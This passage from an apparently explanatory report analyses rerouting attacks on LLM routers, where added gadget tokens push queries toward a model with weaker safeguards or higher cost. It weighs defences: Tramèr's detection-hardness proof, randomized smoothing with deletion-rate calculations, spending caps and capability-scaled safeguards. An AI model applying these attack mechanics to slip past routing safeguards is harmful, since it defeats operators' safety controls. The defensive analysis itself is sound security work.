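Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that, for attacks that make small changes to an input, detecting the altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

Suppose a router has a detector that can reject a query, and measure the distance between two texts by the number of tokens inserted or deleted. The pair is robust at distance ε for a normal query x if it accepts x and routes it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly routes every text within ε of x. Tramèr's method turns this pair into a router that never rejects anything and is robust at half the distance:

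1. Take a query x′ that an attacker has made by changing x by at most ε/2.
2. Search all texts within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Route x′ the same way as that text.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Every text in the search is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so any text the detector accepts has the correct route.

This router would be far too slow to use, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would have to try more than 10²³ five-token sequences. The proof is useful mainly for checking ambitious claims. If a detector caught every ten-token gadget, then a router could resist every five-token gadget, which would be a much bigger achievement than a good filter. Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors and found that, for most of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any known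 at the time.

RerouteGuard's near-perfect accuracy on three known kinds of trigger is consistent with the proof, which concerns every possible trigger. The proof shows that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, not that it is impossible. It also concerns small changes to an input, so it has little bearing on a safeguard that looks for dangerous content, where an attacker can rewrite the request completely.

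### What randomized smoothing can guarantee

Randomized smoothing can prove that small changes to an input won't affect a decision. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and uses the most common label. It then calculates how much an attacker can change the image without changing that label.

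A router could do something similar by making many copies of a query, deleting each token with probability d and choosing the model that wins the most copies. Suppose an attacker adds k tokens to push the query to the strong model. The router deletes all of them in a share dᵏ of the copies, and those copies are no different from copies of the original query. Let s be the share of the original query's copies that go to the strong model. Even if every copy with a surviving added token goes there too, the weak model still wins when

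*dᵏ · (1 − s) > 1/2*

For a query with s = 0.1, the router would need these deletion rates:

| Tokens added by the attacker | Minimum deletion rate | Tokens left from a 50-token query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 22 |
| 3 | 82% | 9 |
| 10 | 94% | 3 |
| 30 | 98% | 1 |

Shafran and colleagues usually used ten-token gadgets, and a router can't judge a question well from three random tokens. With so little text, the router would probably favor the weak model by a smaller majority, which would require an even higher deletion rate.

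Smoothing could therefore protect clear-cut queries against one or two added tokens, and the same calculation works for attacks that push queries to the weak model. Like the robust training for referral systems, it only covers a fixed amount of change, so it offers no useful guarantee against an added sentence or a complete rewrite. It also doesn't make the router's original choice correct. The router has to score many copies of every query, which might be practical for the BERT router but would take a lot of compute for the one based on Llama.

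### Reducing what an attack can gain

An operator who can't make a router's score robust can still limit the consequences of a wrong decision. If every model behind the router is equally safe, a rerouting attack has no safety gap to exploit.

Safeguards cost proportionally more on cheap models. A classifier that costs $0.10 per million tokens, for example, would add 0.4 percent to GPT-4's price of $24.70 but 42 percent to Mixtral's price of $0.24. A cascade that sends only 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier would add about 2 percent to Mixtral's price, but it needs a cheap first check, such as a probe. A probe requires access to the model's activations, so an operator who buys answers through an API usually can't build one.

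Using the same classifier on every model can also cause needless refusals. A request that is dangerous with a very capable model may be harmless with one that can't carry it out. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and topic according to the model's capability, so Opus 4.8 can answer some requests that Fable 5 blocks. This works only if the developer has correctly measured what the weaker model can do. The operator should aim for equal remaining risk across models, which doesn't always require identical safeguards.

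A hard spending cap limits the loss from attacks that raise costs, even if the attacker controls the router completely. At the 2024 prices, an application that splits a million 1,000-token queries a day evenly between GPT-4 and Mixtral would normally cost $12,470 a day. An attack that sent every query to GPT-4 would raise this to $24,700, but a cap of 600,000 GPT-4 queries a day would hold it to $14,916.

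The cap lowers the quality of some answers. If queries arrived evenly through the day, the attack would use up the GPT-4 allowance after 14.4 hours. Mixtral would then answer the remaining 400,000 queries, including about 200,000 that would normally have gone to GPT-4. An attacker who wanted to make other people's answers worse could use up the allowance on purpose. Separate caps for each user would reduce this problem, but as with other per-user limits, attackers could open extra accounts and honest heavy users could reach their caps.

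When the budget for a safety check runs out, the system has to refuse or hold the remaining requests, for the same reason it does when human reviewers are overloaded. OpenAI similarly advises developers whose applications can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to block those actions when no review is available. When Anthropic's fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so flooding the fallback model doesn't get an attacker past the classifier. However, honest users with flagged requests get no answer until the model has capacity again.
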